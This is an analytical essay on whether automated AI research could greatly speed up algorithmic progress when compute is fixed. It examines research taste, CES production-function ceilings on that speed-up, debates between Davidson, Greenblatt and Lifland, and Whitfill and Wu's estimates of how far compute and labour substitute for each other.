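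The forecasters later got answers from twelve people about how the gap in taste is spread over the range of ability. Judging by their answers, a step up in ability near the top improves taste by about the same proportion as an equal step does on average from the median up. This matters for AI because if the gains had flattened out among the best humans, a system that surpassed them would have little more taste to gain.

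Copies of the best researcher would be less useful than a company full of different people at that level, since the copies would share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this loss of diversity could reduce the pace of research to between about 25% and 95% of what it would otherwise be. Sutskever made the same point about copies of himself, and said he would rather have people who think differently. In the calculation behind *AI 2027*'s 25-fold speed-up, raising every researcher to the level of the best contributes a factor of 2.5, working 30 times faster contributes 7, and having 30 times as many researchers contributes 3. After the loss of diversity, the product is about 26.

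### Taste as a product of experiments

Taste may depend on compute rather than being a separate input. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, argues that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments, either their own or other people's. Labs lose taste as people forget or leave, and above all as the field moves on to questions where the old instincts no longer work. Replacing lost taste takes more experiments, so if he is right, a shortage of compute limits taste too.

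If a team runs E experiments a year, gains an amount *a* of taste from each, and loses a fraction δ of its accumulated taste every year, its taste settles at *a*E/δ, where gains equal losses. To double that level, the team must run twice as many experiments, learn twice as much from each, or make its taste last twice as long. For a given type of experiment, running twice as many takes twice the compute. The team could learn more from each only with sharper people or a better organisation, and Sourbut thinks doubling taste this way is very difficult.

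The surveys are partial evidence against Sourbut's view. Respondents thought the taste of the median and the best researcher at one company differed threefold, even though the two have presumably seen experiments of similar number and size, so compute alone cannot explain the gap. Sourbut can reply that the best researchers learn more from each experiment, but it is unclear whether an AI could do the same. Sutskever's view of current models is discouraging, since he told Patel that they generalise "dramatically worse than people" and need far more examples to learn.

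An AI might make up for this by learning from experiments that the lab has already run and paid for. A human researcher knows the details of a few projects, while an AI could read the records of every experiment in the company, including unpublished failures. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training tasks such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, or predicting the main breakthroughs of the last six months with a model whose training data ends before then. They also note that researchers often lack reliable answers for grading such predictions.

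Sourbut raised this possibility himself. He doubts that old records contain everything researchers know, because much of that knowledge is tacit and spread across many people. What an AI learns from the records also goes out of date. If a fifth of the knowledge becomes obsolete each year, an AI that doubles a lab's taste by reading its archive will have only a 50% advantage after three years, unless it keeps learning from new experiments. Better taste would also make the field move faster, so the advantage would shrink sooner.

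Another reply is that an AI can make up for modest taste by thinking much longer before each test. Sourbut expects sharply diminishing returns from this. In the simplest version, the AI generates many proposals and picks the best. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of 10 averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2. Each tenfold increase in thinking adds less than the one before, even if the AI can always recognise its best proposal. Real reasoning can do better because it can refine earlier proposals. Longer searches would also help more if a few ideas are worth hundreds of times as much as a typical one, as one of Forethought's interviewees suspected is true of experiments.

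Jaffe and Sherburn tested the reply on a small scale. They made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. It needed 1.38 times less experiment compute than with its usual maximum reasoning, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no real effect. The extra thinking raised the total cost by 53%, a large increase because each run uses only about $100 of chip time. The same amount of thinking before a $1.9 million test would add almost nothing to the cost, and it would pay for itself if it prevented one mistake in thousands of tests.

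## If compute is fixed, how much can better thinking add?

Economists have a standard formula for what happens when a business gets more of one input and no more of another. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in an April 2025 note for Forethought, to make the sceptics' claim about chips precise enough to examine:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour, meaning all the thinking and coding that people and AI systems put into research. Each is a multiple of today's level, so all three equal 1 today, and a lab with K = 1 and L = 10 has ten times the labour on the same chips. The weight a, between 0 and 1, describes how much compute matters at today's mix of compute and labour. If a is 0.5, one per cent more compute speeds up progress by half a per cent, and so does one per cent more labour. Davidson uses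 0.5 throughout.

The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call the formula the constant-elasticity function because it assumes that σ is the same at every ratio of the two inputs.

At ρ = 1 the inputs add up, and a lab with enough people could do without chips. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ falls to 0 and the formula becomes Y = min(K, L), with inputs needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. At ρ = 0, where σ is 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a · L^(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and compute fixed, a lab needs 100 times the labour to go ten times as fast and 10,000 times the labour to go 100 times as fast. Each extra unit of labour adds less than the last, but a lab with enough labour could still reach any speed.

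### Where the ceiling comes from

If the number of chips is fixed, any negative ρ limits how much extra labour can speed up progress. With ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes Y = [0.5 + 0.5·L^(−0.2)]^(−5), because 1/ρ is −5. The term L^(−0.2) is one divided by the fifth root of L, so it shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At 100,000 times today's labour, it is 0.1. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains, and Y = 0.5^(−5) = 32, which Davidson rounds to about 30. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, arriving today without any new chips, would make algorithmic progress at most about 30 times as fast.

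For any negative ρ the ceiling is a^(1/ρ). The table gives the pace for a = 0.5 and fixed compute.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× | 1,000× | 100,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | 316× | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 18× | 66× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 20× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.5× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

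Raising ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, although σ rises only from 0.83 to 0.91. But even at ρ = −0.2, a lab would need about 14,000 times today's labour to reach 16, half the ceiling.

Davidson concludes from a similar comparison that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference early on, while labour grows by a factor of 10 to 1,000. That is true at ten times the labour, where the two values give 2.8 and 3.2, but the difference seems large at 1,000 times, where they give 10 and 32.

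The ceiling depends about as much on the weight a as on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, it is 411 for a lab with a = 0.3 and 6 for a lab with a = 0.7.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting a higher ceiling

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit a lab with fixed compute to between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had earlier cited a study of American manufacturing that put σ at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a limit of less than six times today's pace. Davidson gives seven reasons why ρ should be closer to zero in AI research.

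Two of them concern the quality of the estimates. Economists struggle to separate the effect of labour from other changes happening at the same time, and in their data the ratio of labour to capital often varies only by a factor of two. Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to extend such results over several orders of magnitude, and the arithmetic supports him. If a lab doubles its labour, its pace rises by a factor of 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.40 at −0.2 and 1.38 at −0.4. These are hard to distinguish in noisy data, yet pace has no ceiling at ρ = 0, a ceiling of 32 times its current level at −0.2 and one of 5.7 times at −0.4. This is a reason to distrust the estimates but not to raise them, because research could also run into a hard limit that nobody would predict from small changes.

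Studies that cover longer periods find higher values of ρ, close to the Cobb-Douglas case. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that firms need time to adapt. If a factory doubles its staff overnight, people queue for the same machines, but over the years managers find ways to use the extra workers. Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise a lab in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, because a lab cannot find every better way of working just by thinking. To learn which small tests predict the results of large ones, for example, the lab has to run both.

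Davidson adds an extreme example, which he thinks came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Enough AIs doing research could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and would need no chips for experiments. Davidson admits this is impractical. It also would not help a lab whose total computing power is fixed, because the AIs run on chips too and would use far more of them doing the arithmetic than the experiment would.

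He puts more weight on the argument that labs need experiments rather than chips. When training methods become twice as efficient, a lab needs half the compute to train a model of given ability, so it can run twice as many tests on the same cluster. K then grows even if nobody buys more chips. A sceptic can answer that only tests near the size of the main run are informative enough. If OpenAI had spent all its 2024 R&D compute, about $5 billion, on tests that each cost 1% of a $400 million main run, it could have run 1,250 of them. A better optimiser makes the tests and the main run more productive by the same factor, so the number stays at 1,250.

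Davidson replies that labs may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He also argues that progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips and so reduced the number of near-frontier tests the world can run. The second reply is shaky. A reader pointed out that a single lab could have kept its own number of tests constant by raising its test budget along with its model budget. Davidson answered, without confidence, that OpenAI's largest runs used to take far less than a tenth of its compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together took about a tenth of its R&D compute, so the number of tests may not have fallen much. Growing budgets may also have hidden a slowdown, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale.

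Davidson also finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, so he rules out any ρ below about −0.3, and he doubts that the maximum speed-up is below thirtyfold. He points to smaller experiments, early stopping, better ideas for new designs and improvements to every layer of the software, few of which have a counterpart in a factory.

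Forethought's interviews with five researchers only partly support this. With a = 0.5 and a ceiling of 10, the formula gives a speed-up of 6.7 for the 900-fold increase in labour that the researchers considered. Three of the five expected less than that over the first few years of progress, between 1.5 and 3.3 times. The five answers correspond to values of ρ from about −1.7 to −0.07. However, the researchers were imagining fast copies of their colleagues, while Davidson is imagining researchers far more capable than any human.

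The reason he considers most important is that a lab has several ways to improve its models. It can extrapolate from small tests, write better software around an existing model or collect data from the model's use. If any one of these depends little on compute, the lab can switch to it once the others stall. Switching raises the ceiling on progress, but perhaps only after a very large increase in labour. Suppose a lab's usual method has ρ = −0.4, and an alternative yields a tenth as much progress today but follows Cobb-Douglas. With 100 times the labour, the usual method gives 3.9 times today's pace, while the alternative only matches today's pace. The alternative becomes faster at around 2,600 times the labour.

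Davidson's remaining argument matters most for research taste. Economists' data cover firms adding workers, not workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Davidson cites the 6.25-fold gap between an all-median and an all-top company in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey. If the company of median researchers starts with labour and compute in balance, no amount of extra labour could produce that gain at ρ = −0.4, and at ρ = −0.2 it would take 116 times the labour. Either ρ is very close to zero or better researchers contribute something that additional researchers do not. Davidson takes this as a reason to raise ρ.

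His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. Despite compute bottlenecks, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40%. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

### Bob's laboratory

Davidson's choice of a = 0.5 drew the sharpest objection. In a comment on the note, Greenblatt argued that the formula assumes neither labour nor compute is already the bottleneck, which he thought would be "an astonishing coincidence" given how much faster compute has grown. He imagined a lab with the same compute as today's but only one employee, Bob, who is as good as the median researcher but thinks ten times more slowly. Assuming a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 there would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed the lab up by a factor of 5.7 at most. Yet real labs, with ordinary researchers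 and the same compute, are far more than 5.7 times faster than Bob's.

The Bob example uses the wrong value for a, the weight on compute. Suppose a real lab has 3,000 researchers and its inputs are in balance. Bob then supplies a 30,000th of its labour, and at ρ = −0.4 the formula makes him about 5,500 times slower than the lab. He has far more chips than he can use, so one per cent more compute would speed him up by less than 0.02%. For him, a is about 0.016, and the ceiling a^(1/ρ) is about 31,000 times his pace, or 5.7 times the real lab's pace. The example does not refute the formula, but it shows that a ceiling is meaningless without a good estimate of a.

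Davidson replied that a = 0.5 is roughly right for real labs, because they pay very high salaries for the best people and their researchers keep asking for more chips, so neither input can be nearly useless. Spending offers a rough check, since in this formula a lab that could buy any amount of both inputs at fixed prices, and spent its money well, would put a share a of its budget into compute. If 70% went to experiment compute, a would be 0.7, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 6 instead of 32. But labs cannot buy people who are much better or faster than the best available, so salaries may be a poor measure of what better thinking would be worth. One reader of the note added that companies hire famous researchers partly to impress investors.

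Greenblatt also noted that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about 100 million times in the 13 years since AlexNet, while the number of people doing frontier research had grown perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times. If the two had been in balance in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, he argued, more chips would by now be almost worthless, and labs would be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips as they got cheaper. He thought this was clearly false. Davidson found the argument convincing and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2 if K means compute.

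He thought a version with the number of near-frontier tests as K would still hold. That number has changed little in a decade, while he guesses that effective labour has grown about tenfold, after allowing for lower average quality and for people getting in each other's way. A lab that was in balance a decade ago, with ρ = −0.4, would now have a = 0.72. More people would still help, but even unlimited labour would make the lab only 2.3 times as fast. The two versions also gave opposite answers when Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used them to estimate σ from four labs' data.

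Greenblatt later developed Bob into a thought experiment with three companies. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, gives each company 10 million H100-years of compute but different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
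| Their quality | median at a frontier company | like a frontier company that hired quickly | level of the world's 100 best |

They guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. AutomatedCorp should then be at least ten times as productive as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to do far worse than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to do only slightly better, has to explain why the returns to labour run out at about the level of today's researchers.

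The formula allows that result. If we leave out quality and use Greenblatt and Lifland's allowance for crowding, NormalCorp has about 150 times as much effective labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 150 times as much as NormalCorp. Under Cobb-Douglas, SlowCorp is 12 times slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp is 12 times faster. If ρ is −0.2 and NormalCorp is in balance, SlowCorp is 22 times slower, and AutomatedCorp is only 6.7 times faster. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a field that loses 99% of its water yields much less, but 100 times as much water hardly helps.

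They doubt that this matters much for AI research, because compute in the field has changed enormously without either input becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans and whose researchers are only as good as the human median. If these aliens asked how much faster research could go, they would have as much reason as anyone to think they were at the balance point.

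Davidson replied to an earlier version of this example that slow aliens could discover their mistake, because they would have idle chips and would not ask for more, whereas human researchers do. That is a fair reply, but he weakened it by adding that even the aliens could use spare chips to search automatically through model designs. He called the aliens probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version.

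In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt suggested another way around a shortage of near-frontier tests. A lab could limit its main run to about 10^25 operations and run many tests close to that size. This would reduce the main run's training compute by a factor of about 1,000, which he equates to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson doubted that experiments on GPT-2-sized models could have led to human feedback, tool use or reasoning models, but 10^25 operations is close to outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute, and human feedback worked well on GPT-4.

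### Taste as labour or as a compute multiplier

The comments on Davidson's note are mostly about how much labour a lab has and how much compute. How much an adviser with good taste could add depends on a question they largely pass over, which is where taste belongs in the formula. Suppose taste improves by a factor T. If that works like having more researchers, T multiplies L:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·(T·L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

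If it means that the lab learns more from each chip-hour, T multiplies K:

Y = [a·(T·K)^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If taste acts as labour, improving it doesn't raise the ceiling on the lab's pace. At ρ = −0.2, perfect judgment takes the lab towards, but never past, 32 times today's pace. If taste multiplies compute, the ceiling rises in proportion to T, as it would if the lab had T times as many chips. Tripling taste then raises the ceiling from 32 to 96 times today's pace.

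The table shows how much faster a lab progresses when its taste doubles or improves tenfold, with K = 1 and a = 0.5. The rows with L = 100, an arbitrary figure, represent a lab where coding agents have made labour plentiful.

| Lab | 2× taste as labour | 2× taste as compute | 10× taste as labour | 10× taste as compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, L = 1 | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Fixed proportions, L = 100 | 1× | 2× | 1× | 10× |
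| ρ = −0.2, L = 1 | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| ρ = −0.2, L = 100 | 1.2× | 1.6× | 1.7× | 4.6× |

In a lab where labour and compute have equal weight, it makes no difference whether better taste acts like extra staff or makes each chip-hour more informative. It does matter when compute is scarce, as the sceptics say it is. If a lab needs labour and compute in fixed proportions and already has plenty of labour, an adviser who acts like extra staff adds nothing, while one who makes each chip-hour ten times as informative is as useful as having ten times the chips. Scarce compute therefore doesn't by itself determine how much taste can add.

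Under Cobb-Douglas with a = 0.5, a tenfold improvement in taste gives 3.2 times the pace, wherever taste enters and however much labour the lab has. People who think ρ is close to zero can therefore largely ignore where it enters, which may be why Davidson could treat smarter researchers as a reason to raise ρ. At ρ = −0.4 the point of entry matters, because even starting from L = 1, unlimited labour cannot raise the lab's pace above 5.7 times its present level, but a compute multiplier combined with more coding agents can.

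A compute multiplier needs those extra agents because the lab can run out of implemented ideas to test. The invented lab prepares 1,000 ideas a month and has chips to test 400. Suppose an adviser redesigns the tests so that each needs a quarter of the compute. The chips could now handle 1,600 tests, but the lab has only 1,000 ready, so it goes 2.5 times as fast instead of four times. In the formula with fixed proportions, the gain stops when T reaches L/K, while at ρ = −0.2 it fades gradually. In the lab with L = 100, the first doubling of taste, when taste multiplies compute, brings a gain of 1.6 times, and another doubling after a hundredfold improvement brings 1.4 times.

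If the same adviser instead doubles the hit rate by selecting better ideas, without changing the tests, Y doubles and nobody has to write extra code. In this formula, doubling both the chips and the labour would have the same effect. Confirming results still takes resources, and a lab can only be selective if it has more ideas than it can test.

So the two halves of experimental taste affect the formula differently. Smaller tests and early stopping free up chips, but the lab then needs more implementation work to use them. Reading a surprising result correctly can avoid a rerun, saving both chips and an engineer's time. Some of an adviser's work is ordinary labour, such as finding a relevant paper in a minute when a researcher would have needed an afternoon. This does little for a lab whose experiments are already waiting for chips.

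## What do the labs' past records show?

Davidson based his values of σ on factory data and his own judgment. Whitfill and Wu, of MIT and Yale, made the first attempt to estimate it from AI companies' own behaviour, in a July 2025 paper revised that August. They infer σ from how much labs increased their compute per employee as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over the past decade. The increase should be large if labs can easily replace people with chips, and close to zero if they need the two in fixed proportions.

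### Rebuilding four labs' accounts

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list add up to 25. The companies publish few of the necessary figures, so most came from other sources.

| Input | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff (H) | PitchBook, a company database | Researchers are a constant share of all staff |
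| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | A year without a major release repeats the year before |
| Research compute (K) | One third of training compute | The ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every lab and year |
| Wages (w) | Financial statements for DeepMind to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, then job adverts and salary websites | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
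| Price of compute (r) | Cloud rental rates, per operation | Each lab used the chips that were typical at the time |

Whitfill and Wu assume that each lab chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do. Under the constant-elasticity formula, that gives

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by σ%. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee does not change at σ = 0. At σ = 1 it rises tenfold, and the lab divides its budget between wages and compute as before. At σ = 2.58 it rises 380-fold, and most of the budget moves to compute. Because the constant differs from lab to lab, the estimate uses only changes within each lab over time.

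### Why the same figures give opposite answers

This regression gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 by the usual method and 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu also simulate errors in their guessed inputs. The larger standard error implies a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 3.9. Anywhere in that range, compute and labour are good substitutes, and extra labour can speed up research without limit.

They then estimated the near-frontier version that Davidson also considered. The number of near-frontier experiments is research compute divided by training compute, times a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. That changes the equation to

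ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(training compute) + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 by the usual method and 0.42 with the simulated errors. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. With the simulated errors, the confidence interval extends up to 0.72, about the figure for American manufacturing that Epoch AI had cited.

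A hypothetical lab shows how the same accounts can support both answers. It starts with 100 employees paid $500,000 each and spends $10 million on experiments. Some years later, a unit of compute costs a tenth as much, and both the main training run and the lab's experiment compute are 1,000 times larger. The lab now spends $1 billion on experiments and has 400 employees at the same pay.

If experiments are measured in raw compute, their price fell tenfold and compute per employee rose 250-fold, a very strong response (σ = 2.4). If they are measured in near-frontier tests, the lab could run exactly as many as before, but each cost 100 times as much. Tests per employee still fell only to a quarter of their earlier level, a weak response (σ = 0.3). By either measure, the lab shifted its spending towards experiments. This suggests that experiments were replacing people if they were getting cheaper,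 or that the lab could not do without them if they were getting more expensive.

The near-frontier estimate has a further problem, because research compute is one third of training compute by assumption. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in every year at every lab. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. The algebra is worse than the footnote suggests. Subtracting ln(training compute) from both sides removes research compute from the equation altogether and leaves

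−ln(H) = σ · ln(w/r) − σ · ln(training compute) + constant

Fitting this equation gives the same coefficient on relative wages, −0.10. The coefficient therefore describes how headcount moved with wages, chip prices and the size of training runs. It is close to zero because, after accounting for the size of their training runs, labs did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. Companies in the middle of a boom might hire that way even if researchers and experiments were good substitutes. The regression also explains 98% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

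Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different samples. The table gives σ, with the standard error that includes simulated data errors in brackets.

| Sample or method | Observations | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
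| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute price adjusted | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The two versions disagree in every row but the last. The raw-compute estimate is much weaker from 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, and its interval there includes values well below 1. Researchers may also have become more productive, which would raise both their pay and the compute each could use. Another check addressed this by using only the part of wage changes that local pay for skilled workers predicts, and gave estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

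### The re-estimate with better algorithms

The bottom row of the table comes from a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Whitfill and Wu had posted their estimate before publishing the paper. One commenter applied Davidson's point that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the price of useful compute fell much faster than rental prices did. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this would make their raw-compute estimate wrong. They had no yearly data on algorithmic efficiency, so they assumed that it doubles every eight months, based on an estimate by Epoch AI, and ran the regression again. σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10).

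The paper includes what appears to be the same result and describes it as "qualitatively similar" to the rest. That description is hard to accept because the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. Whitfill and Wu argue that if σ is below 1, software progress can become explosive with fixed compute only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider implausible. With equal weights, Davidson's formula puts the ceiling at about 330 times today's pace when σ is 0.89. The interval around that estimate, from 0.65 to 1.13, allows for anything from a ceiling of less than four times today's pace to no ceiling.

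However, the 0.89 seems to come from a slip. In the equation that Whitfill and Wu posted, the efficiency gain A lowers the price of compute but does not raise the quantity. A chip that does twice the useful work should count as two chips in the lab's stock as well, so the equation should be

ln(A·K/H) = σ · ln(A·w/r) + constant

Adding the same growth to both compute per employee and wages relative to compute prices moves the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1 but cannot take it below 1, provided that the former grew faster. If both grew steadily, the two published estimates imply that compute per employee rose about 4.1-fold a year and relative wages about 1.7-fold. The corrected σ would then be roughly 1.5, which still suggests that compute and labor are substitutes, though less strongly than the original estimate.

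The adjustment does not affect the near-frontier version, where efficiency gains cancel out unless a lab keeps the capability of its main run fixed.

On the forum, Whitfill and Wu rated their confidence in the numbers as medium. They admitted to a good deal of guesswork and to "a fair amount of vibecoding", meaning that AI wrote much of the code for the data work. They said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to, but that it would not change their minds much. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, did not choose a version in their later paper and called the findings "inconclusive".

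### What would decide between the versions

The case for preferring the near-frontier version rested on a statistical test. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weak when research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute. An error in one year's training figure then appears on both sides of the regression, which makes the two sides look more closely related than they are. Whitfill and Wu also acknowledged on the forum that if both versions are wrong, the extra variable could make the estimate worse.

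Labs could check their own records to see whether tests have to grow with the main run. For each method they adopted, they would need the size of the largest test that persuaded them and the size of the main run at the time. If the ratio of test size to main-run size has stayed near a tenth for a decade, near-frontier experiments are the right unit. If it has fallen to a thousandth while progress held up, raw compute is closer to the right unit, because labs have learned to extrapolate from smaller tests. A constant extrapolation factor in the near-frontier equation does not affect σ, but one that grew over the years would distort the estimate.

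Years in which the main training run shrinks would also help distinguish the near-frontier version from the raw-compute version. OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which made near-frontier tests cheaper on top of any fall in compute prices. If labour and experiments are complements, the lab should then spend a smaller share of its budget on compute, whereas the raw-compute version with σ above 1 implies a larger share. OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose about 1.8-fold in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, so compute spending per employee may have fallen, which fits the near-frontier version. But total staff includes the people who sell and support ChatGPT, and one year at one company is weak evidence.

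Better data on inputs have appeared since the paper was published. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's tax filings to build a series of its R&D compute spending, which would remove the need for a fixed ratio for that company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use, divided between R&D and inference. Neither source separates experiments from training, but the near-frontier version needs that split.

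### What neither version measures

Both versions depend on very little independent information. The four companies rent similar chips at similar prices, so the 27 observations are closer to one decade-long trend in which compute got cheaper and everything else grew. The usual standard errors treat each company as a separate cluster, which is unreliable with only four clusters. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that most of these companies don't have to publish the figures, and that what they do say can be very imprecise or selective.

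One reader pointed out that the paper's method gives OpenAI about $30 million of research compute across 2023 and 2024, when the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied, correctly, that underestimating every year by the same factor changes only the constant, not the estimate of σ. The same reasoning applies to the one-to-three ratio, which is far from Epoch AI's estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute. But if labs used a growing share of their compute for experiments as chips got cheaper, the error was not constant, and the true σ in the raw-compute version is higher than 2.58.

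The measure of pay could bias the estimate the other way. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is always 40% of total pay, but employees of these companies receive much of their pay in shares, whose value has risen enormously. If total pay grew faster than the wage figures, the relative price of labour rose more than measured, and labs responded to it less strongly than estimated.

The assumption that labs buy the cheapest mix may also be wrong. A forum reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times as productive, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times as productive. A lab that believed this and could buy both freely would spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips. The nearest real figures are from OpenAI, which spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Labs may be unable to absorb new people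 fast enough, or may get chips through deals with investors, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. Either would make their spending a poor guide to what each input is worth to them.

The labs' records are nearly useless for measuring research taste. The wage series is meant to track the price of research labour, but the headcount behind it includes everyone on the payroll. It counts a thousand ordinary engineers the same as a thousand exceptional researchers, which Whitfill and Wu list among their simplifications. A reader raised the same objection that Davidson makes to economists' data, that it covers extra workers but not smarter or faster ones.

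The regression also misses lasting differences in taste, because each lab has its own constant, which removes any advantage a company keeps throughout the period. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites two DeepSeek methods as examples of great research taste: MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. If such taste let DeepSeek do more with fewer chips in both of its years in the data, it did not affect the estimate of σ. If a lab's taste improved instead, the regression would treat the resulting change in compute per employee as a response to prices.

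### Experiments on compute budgets

Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued later in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from data like these and should run experiments. They proposed giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each produced. Random assignment matters because labs normally give more chips to the projects and people they expect to succeed. Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing how often methods that work in small training runs work in large ones, which bears directly on the choice between the two versions. They conceded that a test at frontier scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

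In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed random allocation of labour and compute among the data they wanted from labs, and called it expensive. They suggested using AI agents instead of human researchers to lower the cost. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

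The survey could rule out a σ near 0 but not much else, because doubling the number of researchers has almost the same effect at most other values. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 35 times as fast if σ is 2.58 but only 3.9 times as fast if it is 0.71, and even a crude experiment could detect that difference. No lab can hire a hundred times its staff for a trial, but it can run a hundred times as many agents, so an experiment with agents would be both more informative and cheaper.

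However, agents may use extra resources badly. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research tasks, performance typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, the agents used compute disproportionately on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments, apparently because they lost track of what they had done. More resources were still associated with slightly better results overall. Measuring σ with these agents might reveal a ceiling caused by their poor memory rather than a shortage of chips.

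Studies that let agents choose how much compute to use do not settle the matter either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs of coding agents on open models and found that runs using more of their compute budget scored higher. The rank correlation was 0.55 among runs with the same agent and model, and it was positive for every pairing of the two. But this may be because agents continue when their search is going well. Among runs that used more than three quarters of their budget, the correlation fell to 0.12 and was not distinguishable from zero, though such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget did not stop early. They all completed the 40 permitted experiments, using methods that needed less compute.

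*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing AI research agents, comes closest to what Ho and Whitfill proposed. The experimenter sets a total budget, and the system charges the agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them. The agent can check its balance, and when the money runs out, the system stops even a training run in progress. Repeating a task with different budgets and everything else fixed would show how much compute alone adds. To estimate σ, an experimenter would also have to vary the number of agents or how long they may think, preferably by a factor of 100. These experiments could show whether tests must grow with the main run only if some budgets were large enough to train models at several very different scales.

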